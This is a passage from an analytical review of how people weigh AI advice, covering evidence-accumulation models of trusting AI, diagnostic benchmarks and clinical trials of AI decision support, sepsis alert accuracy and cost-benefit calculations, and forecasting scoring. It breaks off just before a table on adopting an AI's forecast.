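Experiments give some reason to interpret the parameters this way. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) report in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* that stressing accuracy over speed tends to raise thresholds, and that evidence for the right answer builds faster when that answer is easier to see. However, few manipulations affect only one parameter.

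### Slower answers to advice from an "AI"

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people treat AI advice more cautiously than human advice by fitting the ballistic model to judgments of X-rays. In the first experiment, 46 people recruited online saw 196 images twice, each time with a diagnosis of "fractured" or "not fractured" above the image. The diagnoses supposedly came from an AI in one block and from other participants in the other. People pressed a key to agree or disagree, and a message urged them to hurry if they were slow. The researchers meant the advice to be right about 65% of the time in both blocks, but a coding error made it 64% in the AI block and 67% in the human block.

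People took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's advice than to the other adviser's. They agreed with 82% of right advice and 26% of wrong advice, with no detectable difference between the two advisers. The coding error can't explain the delay, because wrong advice slowed people by 125 milliseconds, so three more wrong diagnoses per hundred would add only about 4 milliseconds to the average.

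Van Maanen and colleagues compared eight versions of the model. In the version that fitted best, thresholds differed between the advisers, but the rates at which evidence built up did not. A second group of 46 people then did the same task, except that the human advice now came supposedly from trained radiologists, and both advisers were right 60% of the time. The table shows the estimated probability that the threshold was higher for AI advice, where 50% would mean no evidence either way:

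| Advice | Person's response | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agree | 99% | 82% |
| Right | Disagree | 82% | 31% |
| Wrong | Agree | 94% | 70% |
| Wrong | Disagree | 93% | 83% |

The researchers had expected the contrast with radiologists to make people more averse to the AI. Instead, the delay shrank to 47 milliseconds. They call the second experiment a replication. That is fair for the delay, but the evidence for higher thresholds was much weaker.

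In both experiments, people needed less evidence to agree with advice than to disagree with it, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. This difference was 5 to 30 times as large as the difference between AI and human advice. It was sensible to agree more readily, because the advice was usually right.

### Caution or aversion?

Van Maanen and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion, or mistrust of machine advice, takes the form of increased caution. In the first experiment, though, people adopted advice from the AI as often as advice from humans. A measure based only on choices, such as the one in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), would have detected no aversion. That measure separates a general tendency to accept or reject advice from the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and neither appeared to depend on the adviser.

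Someone with a higher threshold for both responses looks longer at the X-ray before agreeing or disagreeing, and so should accept more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong advice. That isn't reluctance to accept advice either, and it would be a reasonable way to treat an unfamiliar adviser if the delay does little harm.

People can also become more cautious when they expect an AI to help. In Kloft, Welsch and colleagues' (2023) *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, 64 people identified briefly flashed letters, and for half of the trials they wrongly believed that an AI was adapting the task to them. Most expected to do better with the AI, even when the researchers had told them that it made performance worse. When they believed the AI was on, the 58 people in the analysis responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611, and were right 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%.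 The fitted diffusion model had a higher drift rate and a slightly higher threshold. A higher threshold when people think an AI is helping therefore doesn't necessarily reflect distrust.

Thresholds may not have caused the delay in the X-ray task either. None of the eight versions let non-decision time differ between AI and human advice. If people took 90 milliseconds longer to take in the AI's advice before judging the image, they would respond more slowly but agree just as often, as they did in the first experiment. Adding a version in which non-decision time depends on the adviser could test this.

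One result of the second experiment looks more like aversion. When an X-ray showed no fracture and the advice was right, people agreed with 92% of the radiologists' advice and 88% of the AI's. Caution doesn't fully explain this, because higher thresholds alone should have made people accept more of the AI's right advice. Van Maanen and colleagues suggest that evidence for agreeing may have built up more slowly on these images, but their design couldn't test this. Trusting a trained radiologist over an unnamed AI may also be good judgment if the person knows nothing else about either. "Slower responding" is therefore a safer description of the first experiment than "algorithm aversion", and the second gives only modest evidence of aversion.

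### Advice that holds back the other answer

The X-ray experiments compared two labels for similar advice. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, compared having an automated aid with having none. Twenty-four people each judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft on a simulated air traffic control display, deciding within eight seconds whether the two would pass too close to each other. In half of the blocks, an aid that was right 90% of the time recommended an answer. The next table compares these trials with similar ones without the aid:

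| Aid's advice | Accuracy with aid | Accuracy without | Time for correct answers with aid | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Right advice made people more accurate but no faster, while wrong advice made them less accurate and much slower to reach the correct answer. We would expect this if advice mainly slows the build-up of evidence for the answer it opposes. In the fitted ballistic model, evidence for the opposed answer did build up much more slowly than without advice, while evidence for the recommended answer built up only slightly faster and thresholds hardly changed.

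Strickland and colleagues argue that this is a safe way to use imperfect advice. Advice that only holds back the alternative answer can't trigger a response by itself, because the person still needs evidence from the display to reach a threshold. If advice added strongly to the evidence for an answer, it could trigger that answer before the person had looked at the aircraft.

However, the payment scheme strongly discouraged copying the aid. Accepting wrong advice cost nine times as much as rejecting correct advice. In a block of 600 trials, someone who always copied the aid would have gained 540 points and lost 540 (9 × 60), ending with zero. The participants didn't know the exact weights, but they were told in the instructions that accepting wrong advice was much more costly.

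People use more reliable advice differently. A follow-up experiment in *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. With the 75% aid, people mostly treated the advice as a reason to doubt the alternative. With the 95% aid, the advice also added directly to the evidence for the recommended answer, more so in people who trusted the aid more. A fixed aversion to algorithms wouldn't explain this difference.

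The 2026 guide reanalyses another aircraft experiment, in which people sometimes also had to watch for particular call signs. When they had this second task, advice clearly held back the answer it opposed. Without the second task, the estimated effect was very probably above zero, but the Bayes factor, which compares the support for an effect with the support for none, was 1.0, favouring neither.

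When every case is equally difficult, independent advice should ideally shift a person's starting point once, as an AI's answer did in the calculations with clues. If the advice instead changes the rate at which evidence builds up, its influence grows the longer the person looks, much as if they were counting the same advice repeatedly. Strickland and colleagues tested whether the aid's recommendation shifted people's starting point and found no support for this. But continued influence can be sensible when difficulty varies, because a person who is still undecided after two seconds probably has a hard case, where the aid's advice deserves more weight.

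Strickland and colleagues' analysis also raises a problem for the X-ray results. They didn't let thresholds depend on which answer was right, because a person who already knew that would have no decision to make. In the best-fitting X-ray models, thresholds did depend on whether the advice was right. In the first experiment, the threshold for agreeing with human advice was 3.51 when the advice was right and 2.58 when it was wrong. People couldn't have set these thresholds before judging the image, so some of what the fit attributes to thresholds must come from another part of the decision. This makes it harder to interpret the smaller threshold difference between AI and human advice as caution.

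### Choosing an adviser, and using a poor one

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, applied the diffusion model to the earlier choice of whom to ask. They gave 102 Colombian students 30 imaginary situations, some calling for factual guidance and others for help with a personal matter. The students moved a slider towards an AI or a human. They tended to prefer the AI for facts and the human for personal matters, with average drift rates of 1.26 towards the AI and 0.70 towards the human. The starting point was almost exactly neutral and thresholds differed little, so the researchers concluded that the preferences came from how fast evidence built up.

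The neutral starting point is evidence against a general lean towards either adviser. But the model uses the same starting point for every situation, so any difference between factual and personal questions had to appear in its other parameters. The drift rates correlated with the slider positions at 0.74 on average, which the researchers treat as support for the model. This is a weak check, because the model was fitted to choices taken from the same slider.

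The advisers gave no advice, and the AI was always on the left. Estimated non-decision time was about 2.4 seconds, which is far longer than a key press takes and probably includes reading and moving the slider. The experiment shows that students prefer different advisers for different questions, but it can't show how much evidence they would want before accepting an answer.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, varied the reliability of the advice and the difficulty of the task. In each of two experiments, 36 students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%, no better than a coin toss, and each had its own avatar. Instead of fitting an accumulation model, the researchers compared the spread of response times with and without an aid:

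$$C(t) = \frac{\ln F_{\text{unaided}}(t)}{\ln F_{\text{aided}}(t)},$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of responses made by time $t$. A value of 1 means that the aid makes no difference to speed. If people have made 50% of their responses after 600 milliseconds without the aid and 60% with it, the value is 1.36, so the aid has speeded them up.

Overall, right advice did not significantly improve performance on this measure, even when it came from the 82% aid. Wrong advice reduced efficiency on the easy shapes in the first experiment and on all shapes in the second, where the type of aid changed from trial to trial. As in the aircraft task, wrong advice slowed people more than right advice helped them. The 82% aid did improve accuracy on difficult shapes in the second experiment, so measuring speed alone misses part of the aid's value.

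Before analysing the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed four people who were wrong more than half of the time when the 82% aid misled them on difficult shapes. The researchers took these errors as a sign that the four weren't engaging with the task. But these may have been the people who deferred most, and who could have gained the most speed from correct advice. The time needed to read the advice could also have cancelled out some of that gain. The aircraft analysis can't separate reading time from decision time either, because it allowed only one non-decision time per person, with or without advice.

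### From seconds to clues

Even a well-fitting model may have more than one interpretation. In the diffusion model, multiplying drift, noise and threshold by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged, so researchers have to fix one of them. The 7.5% higher threshold in the first table therefore predicts the same data as a drift rate and a noise level that are both 7% lower. Researchers who hold noise constant will call the result caution, but people might be taking in evidence more slowly and more steadily. An independent check, such as paying people to be faster or more accurate, would help to show whether the estimated threshold responds as it should.

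The models also assume that decisions are quick and made in a single stage, with constant parameters, as *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* explains. The X-ray task may violate the single-stage assumption, because a person could first decide whether the bone is broken and then compare that judgment with the advice. Longer tasks give people more time to reread and change their minds. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people took 28.9 seconds on average with an AI design based on recommendations and 48.5 seconds with one based on hypotheses, with no significant difference in accuracy. That paper also reports changes in a "decision threshold", but there the term refers to how readily people chose one answer over the other, not how much evidence they gathered before choosing.

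In a tossup, the drift rate should rise as the clues get easier, and a player's response time depends largely on how fast the moderator reads. A model for this task would need to track the evidence clue by clue and let the threshold fall as a rival becomes more likely to buzz. It would also need to distinguish a player thinking about the AI's answer from one who has decided to wait for the next clue.

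It is therefore unclear whether a 90-millisecond delay on a still image predicts any delay in a tossup. If people raised their threshold for clues by the same 7.5% as in the worked example, someone who would normally answer at 95% confidence would wait until 96%. If each clue is right 70% of the time, the extra evidence needed is about a quarter of what one clue provides. A player might well be much more cautious when a wrong answer loses points and the next clue is a few seconds away, but none of these experiments measured that.

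## Clinical triage and diagnosis

Researchers have studied AI in triage and diagnosis in two main ways. Some take finished cases with known diagnoses and reveal them in stages to models and doctors. Others study AI already used in hospitals and clinics, where staff act on its advice and nobody can observe what would have happened without that advice.

### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a benchmark from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, antibiotics haven't helped a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. A doctor or a model can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to one final diagnosis.

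A separate model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only if someone asks for it. Requests must be specific, so "blood work" isn't enough. At first, the gatekeeper answered "not available" if a result was missing from the published case, but this revealed which tests were irrelevant. It now makes up a result that fits the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that leaked the diagnosis.

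Another model grades the final diagnosis and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, however many questions it includes, and test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 price list.

Nori and colleagues compared 21 physicians with several models and with their own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator. In this system, one model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The last two watch the costs and check the panel's work. All three versions in the table use OpenAI's o3:

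| Who made the diagnosis | Right | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several orchestrator panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap. But the physicians' working conditions probably explain some of it. They couldn't use search engines, language models or other online sources. All were generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also asked them to finish as many cases as possible, which gave them a reason to stop early that the models lacked. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes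 on each case.

Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, though. The physicians spent slightly more per case than GPT-4o and were right less than half as often, so they also differed in what they knew or which tests they chose. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how confident the physicians were when they stopped.

One case shows how much the choice of evidence matters. A patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrator asked early whether the patient had swallowed any sanitizer. The patient admitted it, and a few tests confirmed it, for a total cost of $795.

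The benchmark reports cost and accuracy separately, so it doesn't determine when someone should stop gathering information, which depends on what a correct diagnosis is worth. Compared with GPT-4o, o3 spends about $17,400 per additional correct diagnosis. Going from the budgeted orchestrator to the combined panels costs about $85,500 per additional correct diagnosis, which might be worthwhile for a curable cancer but not for an illness that will pass without treatment.

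The benchmark doesn't account for time. The orchestrator correctly diagnosed 83.9% of the 56 recent cases whether it ordered tests in batches or one by one. Ordering them one by one cut the cost from $5,084 to $3,991, since each result could make later tests unnecessary. But in a hospital, a patient might have to wait hours for each result, and a doctor with a very sick patient may sensibly order everything at once.

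None of the physicians saw the AI's answers, so the benchmark compares people with AI but doesn't test whether people know when to defer to it. It also contains no healthy patients, so a system that kept testing until it found something rare would face no penalty other than higher testing costs.

### From triage to admission

Real emergency visits include a deadline of sorts. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital to o1, an OpenAI model, and to two experienced physicians. They all read each record as it stood at three points and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

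| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

With only the triage record, o1 diagnosed more cases correctly than either physician did with the emergency physician's notes and test results. Between triage and admission, the two physicians added 18 and 15 correct diagnoses, while o1 added 11, so its lead over the first physician shrank from nine cases to two. If a doctor could rely on the model's list of diagnoses at triage, waiting for more tests would therefore be worth less, and it would more often make sense to act early.

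However, listing five possible diagnoses is different from making a clinical decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects to a press release that described the result as outperforming doctors in "emergency room decisions". The task was to give a second opinion from a record, without managing a patient in real time. Brodeur and colleagues make a similar point. At triage, the urgent decision is often whom to see first, and a nurse can make it correctly without knowing the diagnosis.

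The 2024 preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, shows two other limits. The hospital had admitted every patient in the sample, so the model never had to recognise someone who could safely go home. The records also included other clinicians' conclusions, with the nurse's presumptive diagnosis and urgency rating in the triage record and the treating doctors' assessments in later ones. The physicians in the study read the same notes, so the comparison is fair, but a treating doctor who asked o1 for a second opinion might get an answer based partly on their own assessment.

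*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how clinicians' input affects the advice of eight models. When a clinician shares a list of diagnoses or a plan, the AI's later advice can improve or get worse. A doctor who wants independent evidence should therefore ask the AI before telling it what they suspect.

Models do much worse when they have to follow a triage conversation as it happens. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed six models progressively longer portions of nurse-patient conversations and asked them to rate urgency at five points. They measured agreement with the correct rating using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises a rating that is two levels off four times as heavily as one that is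 one level off. Three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, while the best model scored 0.295. The models relied too heavily on the complaint that brought the patient in.

The same models agreed much better with the correct ratings when they read completed records. This suggests that o1 may have done well at triage because a nurse had already asked the questions, picked out what mattered and written it down. Rating urgency is also a different task from listing diagnoses, and an AI could be good at only one of them. AI generated 425 of the 475 conversations, so the size of the gap may differ with real patients.

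### Clinicians who use AI during a visit

These comparisons leave out what clinicians do with an AI's advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied this in a randomized trial at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see most patients without a doctor. For 52 of them, GPT-4o read the notes as they typed and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. The other 51 used the same record system without the AI.

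Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the other group. Failures included return visits for unresolved symptoms, missed diagnoses and unplanned moves to emergency care. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics, which may be why the adjustment reversed the direction of the difference. The trial rules out a large effect in either direction but not a small benefit.

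An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. It rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of these choices justified.

The panel judged 716 choices unjustified, and at most 82 of them involved advice that it hadn't rated as safe and appropriate. So in at least 634 cases, clinicians made the wrong choice about good advice, presumably by ignoring it or following only part of it. Under-reliance therefore seems to have been the more common error. Red alerts are a special case, though, because they appear when the AI flags a problem with something the clinician has just written. Quizbowl teams were also slowest to take an AI's answer when they were confident in their own.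 The panel had read the AI's advice too, which may have made the clinicians' choices look worse.

An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered about 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the AI. These results are compatible with the trial's. In both groups of the trial, about 98% of patients recovered without a treatment failure, so even a real improvement in decisions would change few outcomes within two weeks.

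An AI may also save time without making diagnoses more accurate. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which a language model reduced physicians' time per case but did not change their accuracy. We would expect this result if physicians kept the same threshold for deciding and reached it sooner with the AI's help, but it could also happen if they checked less.

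When the AI joins in may also matter. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing an AI's suggestions with others who used the AI while they were still reasoning. Those who answered first corrected some of their mistakes, but they also sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. On one group of cases, their accuracy with the AI ranged only from 46.7% to 50%, although it had varied widely without it. This narrow range could mean that the physicians mostly adopted the AI's answers, which helps the weakest of them most.

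Clinicians' use of these tools rose over time in one study and fell in another. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an earlier version of the Kenyan system, which clinicians used in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations, with use rising over three months. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* found that use in a hospital emergency department fell steadily over four weeks. Emergency staff may have had less time to consult the AI, or may have learned little from it.

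### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which the body damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids are associated with lower mortality, but the early signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are also common in patients who don't have it. Many hospitals therefore run a model that recalculates each patient's risk as new measurements arrive and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier alerts, but more of them are false. Each false alarm takes attention from other patients and makes staff less likely to respond to later alerts.

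Three figures describe how well such an alert works. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are correct. Lead time is how long the alert arrives before an event, or before anyone else notices it. A model with excellent sensitivity can still be useless if its alerts come after the doctor has started treatment.

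The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from a company whose record software many American hospitals use. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent evaluation found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) and that only 12% of its alerts were correct (its precision), so staff would have had to check about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis.

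Other evaluations use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

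A later test examined how well the model performed before clinicians had acted. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time across all its predictions. The figure fell to 63% for predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. These percentages are probably AUROCs, since the article also says that the model missed two thirds of cases in practice. If so, 50% is chance, and the model did barely better than that when a warning would have been most useful.

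The article concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, and these orders enter the record. An alert based on the orders gives the doctor no new evidence, like the AI in the earlier example that picks whichever answer the clues best support. The drop in accuracy doesn't fully prove that the model was detecting suspicion, because signs of sepsis are also weaker earlier on, which would make the task harder for any model. Either way, staff can't rely on the model for an early warning.

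Epic has since released a new version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, with large differences between hospitals. Precision was still low, and the number of alerts was still high.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee early warnings. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many evaluations treat each patient as a single case, for example by using the highest score during the stay. Suppose a patient's risk score is 10% for two days, then jumps to 90% an hour after the first dose of antibiotics. An evaluation that includes the late score would count the patient as a success, even though the alert came too late to help.

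### Prompt confirmation and survival

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, has better results. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes its use at five hospitals. It gave 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient visits, or about one for every 15 visits. Its sensitivity for sepsis was 82%, and 38% of the alerts that staff evaluated turned out to be sepsis. Similar alerts based on fixed criteria usually have a precision below 20%. Staff evaluated 89% of all alerts, 73% of them within three hours.

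This precision came partly from delaying alerts. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made the version at one hospital wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. In terms of the speed–accuracy tradeoff, they raised the threshold, giving up some lead time for fewer false alarms.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner and that relative mortality was about 18% lower. Together, the two mortality figures imply that roughly 18% of patients died after a slow response and 15% after a prompt one.

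This doesn't show that responding promptly saved them, because nobody assigned the response times at random. A patient with obvious sepsis is easy to confirm and also easy to treat correctly, while one with several other illnesses may be harder to diagnose and more likely to die in any case. Staffing could have the same effect. Suppose half of the patients are on quiet wards, where staff confirm 80% of alerts within three hours and 12% of patients die. The other half are on busy wards, where staff confirm 40% promptly and 20% die. On neither ward does a prompt confirmation change anyone's chances:

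| | Prompt confirmation | Slow or no confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet ward, out of 1,000 patients | 800 | 200 |
| Busy ward, out of 1,000 patients | 400 | 600 |
| Deaths | 96 + 80 = 176 | 24 + 120 = 144 |
| Mortality | 14.7% | 18.0% |

The difference is 3.3 points, the same as in the TREWS study, even though responding faster saved nobody. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the record, such as age and blood pressure, but the record may contain little about how busy the ward was. The comparison could also understate the benefit if staff respond fastest to the sickest patients.

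*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomized trial in Thailand that compared emergency care with and without an AI alert. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it. At three hours, the gap was about 5.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, but it doesn't show how many lives the earlier treatment saves.

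### When acting on an alert pays

Suppose that treating 1,000 sepsis patients an hour sooner saves four lives. Giving the same treatment to 1,000 patients without sepsis does as much harm as two deaths, through side effects and delays in finding the real illness. Checking 1,000 alerts takes time from other patients, which does as much harm as 0.4 deaths. These invented numbers illustrate how precision, lead time and harm together determine whether alerts help patients.

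Let $p$ be the precision of the alert and $L$ its lead time in hours, measured from the moment when staff would otherwise have started treatment. Let $b$ be the lives saved per hour, $h$ the harm of unnecessary treatment and $c$ the harm from checking, all per 1,000 patients. Treating everyone with an alert does more good than harm when

$$p\,b\,L > (1-p)\,h + c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{h+c}{bL+h}.$$

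The next table applies this to different lead times, and also shows what happens if unnecessary treatment is twice as harmful:

| Lead time | Precision needed if $h = 2$ | Precision needed if $h = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 24% | 37% |
| 4 hours | 13% | 22% |
| 6 hours | 9% | 16% |

With $h = 2$, an alert with 38% precision, like that of TREWS, is worthwhile if it arrives about 1.1 hours before staff would have acted. An alert with 12% precision, like that of the first Epic model, must arrive 4.5 hours ahead. If staff have already started treatment, the lead time is zero and the alert is not worthwhile at any level of precision.

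Whether to act on an alert depends heavily on how many lives each hour of earlier treatment saves, so the cause of the TREWS result matters. If the whole 3.3-point difference in mortality came from giving antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner, each hour would save about 18 lives per 1,000 patients, and an alert with that lead time would need only 7% precision to be worth acting on. If each hour saves four lives per 1,000, the alert would need 26% precision. An alert with 12% precision would be worth acting on in the first case but harmful in the second.

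Doctors can also order a test before treating. Suppose a blood test takes an hour and always gives the right answer, and the alert comes four hours early. At 12% precision, treating every patient immediately does net harm equivalent to losing 0.24 lives per 1,000 alerts, while testing first saves the equivalent of 1.04 lives. An alert too unreliable to justify immediate treatment can therefore still justify a test. At 38% precision, treating immediately is better, saving 4.44 lives against 4.16 for testing first. The two options are equally good at a precision of one third, where the harm of an hour's delay to the sepsis patients equals the harm of unnecessary treatment to the others.

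Precision is also an average across alerts. An alert that barely passes the model's threshold is less likely to be right than one far above it. If the average alert's benefits barely match its harms, the weakest alerts do more harm than good, so the hospital should raise the threshold.

Alert fatigue is another reason for a higher threshold. The calculation treats $c$ as fixed, but each false alarm can also make staff less likely to respond to later alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If staff respond to true and false alerts at the same rate, a model with 33% sensitivity and a 13% response rate leads to a response for about 4% of sepsis patients. The TREWS figures of 82% and 73% give 60% within three hours. This comparison is rough, because the Epic figures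 come from different studies and staff can probably recognise some true alerts, but it shows that staff response can matter as much as the model's accuracy.

### AI at the triage desk

An AI that recommends a triage category affects every patient who comes in, so a hospital should want to know how often nurses overrule it and whether they are right to. There is little public evidence on this. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found that only 8 of 20 studies had tested AI in live or prospective emergency settings, most of them single-hospital studies. They covered topics including heart attack detection, hepatitis C screening and antibiotic use. Some found faster treatment, and at least one found that a model did worse in live use than on past records.

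Hospitals are nevertheless starting to use AI for triage. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes a system in nine emergency departments in Shanghai that reads a patient's vital signs and main complaint and recommends one of four urgency levels. The study surveyed nurses about whether they intended to use the system, so it doesn't measure how well they judge its advice. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports that at a hospital in Haifa, an AI that suggests diagnoses and treatments has shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour. The figure comes from the developers, and there is no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital might explain it.

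Even a precise override rate would be hard to interpret, as with the prison staff in Catalonia who nearly always agreed with a system's predictions. Researchers would also need the rating each nurse gave before seeing the AI's, and they would have to account for the effect of the AI's rating on the patient. If a nurse accepts an "urgent" rating, the patient sees a doctor sooner and may recover quickly as a result, which could make the rating look like a false alarm.

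### Staged cases compared with live systems

The staged cases suggest that AI can help most early on, while the sepsis studies show how that advantage can disappear in use. One reason is that the mix of patients differs. Suppose a model detects 80% of patients with an illness and correctly clears 80% of those without it. If half of the patients in a test are ill, 80% of its alerts are right. In a hospital where 5% are ill, only 17% are right, even though the model distinguishes the two groups equally well. Nori and colleagues' cases include only ill patients, and Brodeur and colleagues' include only patients who needed to be admitted, so neither set can be used to estimate how many false alarms the same AI would cause in a waiting room.

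Another reason is that clinicians' own reasoning gets into the evidence. The Epic model lost most of its apparent skill when researchers removed the predictions made after clinicians acted. Researchers could apply the same check to a staged case without a hospital trial. They could remove the nurse's presumptive diagnosis from the triage record and the doctors' assessments from the later ones, then measure how much of o1's accuracy remains. If it stayed at about 67% on the triage record, that would be much stronger evidence that a doctor could learn something from o1 at triage.

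Live studies could borrow the main strength of the staged cases by separating what the doctor would have decided from what the AI advised. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians on site then examined and treated the same patients, and assessed both plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests provided another check for common conditions. With this design, researchers can count both over-reliance and under-reliance with real patients, but only at one point in each visit. An emergency department could use the same design at triage and again when the first test results arrive, to find out whether staff rely on the AI more at the stage where it is more accurate than they are.

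## Forecasting questions that resolve over time

Unlike a doctor, who can't undo a treatment, a forecaster can change a forecast the next day. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked tournament participants whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Forecasters answer such a question with a probability, which they can revise as news arrives over the following weeks, until the question resolves (the answer becomes known).

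Some tournaments use time-averaged scoring to reward people for being right early. They score the forecast that stands on each day and average the scores over all the days the question is open. On a 50-day question about an event that happens, someone who says 90% throughout gets a Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.01. Someone who says 50% for forty days and then 90% scores 0.202, although both end with the same forecast.

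Waiting can therefore lower the score, as it can in a tossup, but forecasters have little reason to wait because they can revise their forecasts. A quizbowl player who buzzes gives up the chance to hear more clues, but under time-averaged scoring, today's forecast doesn't limit tomorrow's. Forecasters do best by stating their current probability every day, however weak the evidence, and changing it when the evidence changes. A forecaster with an AI adviser mainly has to decide how far to move towards the AI's forecast today.

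### When to adopt an AI's forecast

Suppose that a question is open for 50 days, the forecaster stands at 0.5, and the AI says 0.8. Each day at 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Each day at 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. That averages 0.16 if such events happen 80% of the time, as the AI's forecast implies, and 0.28 if they happen only 60% of the time. The table gives the expected score over the whole question, where lower is better:

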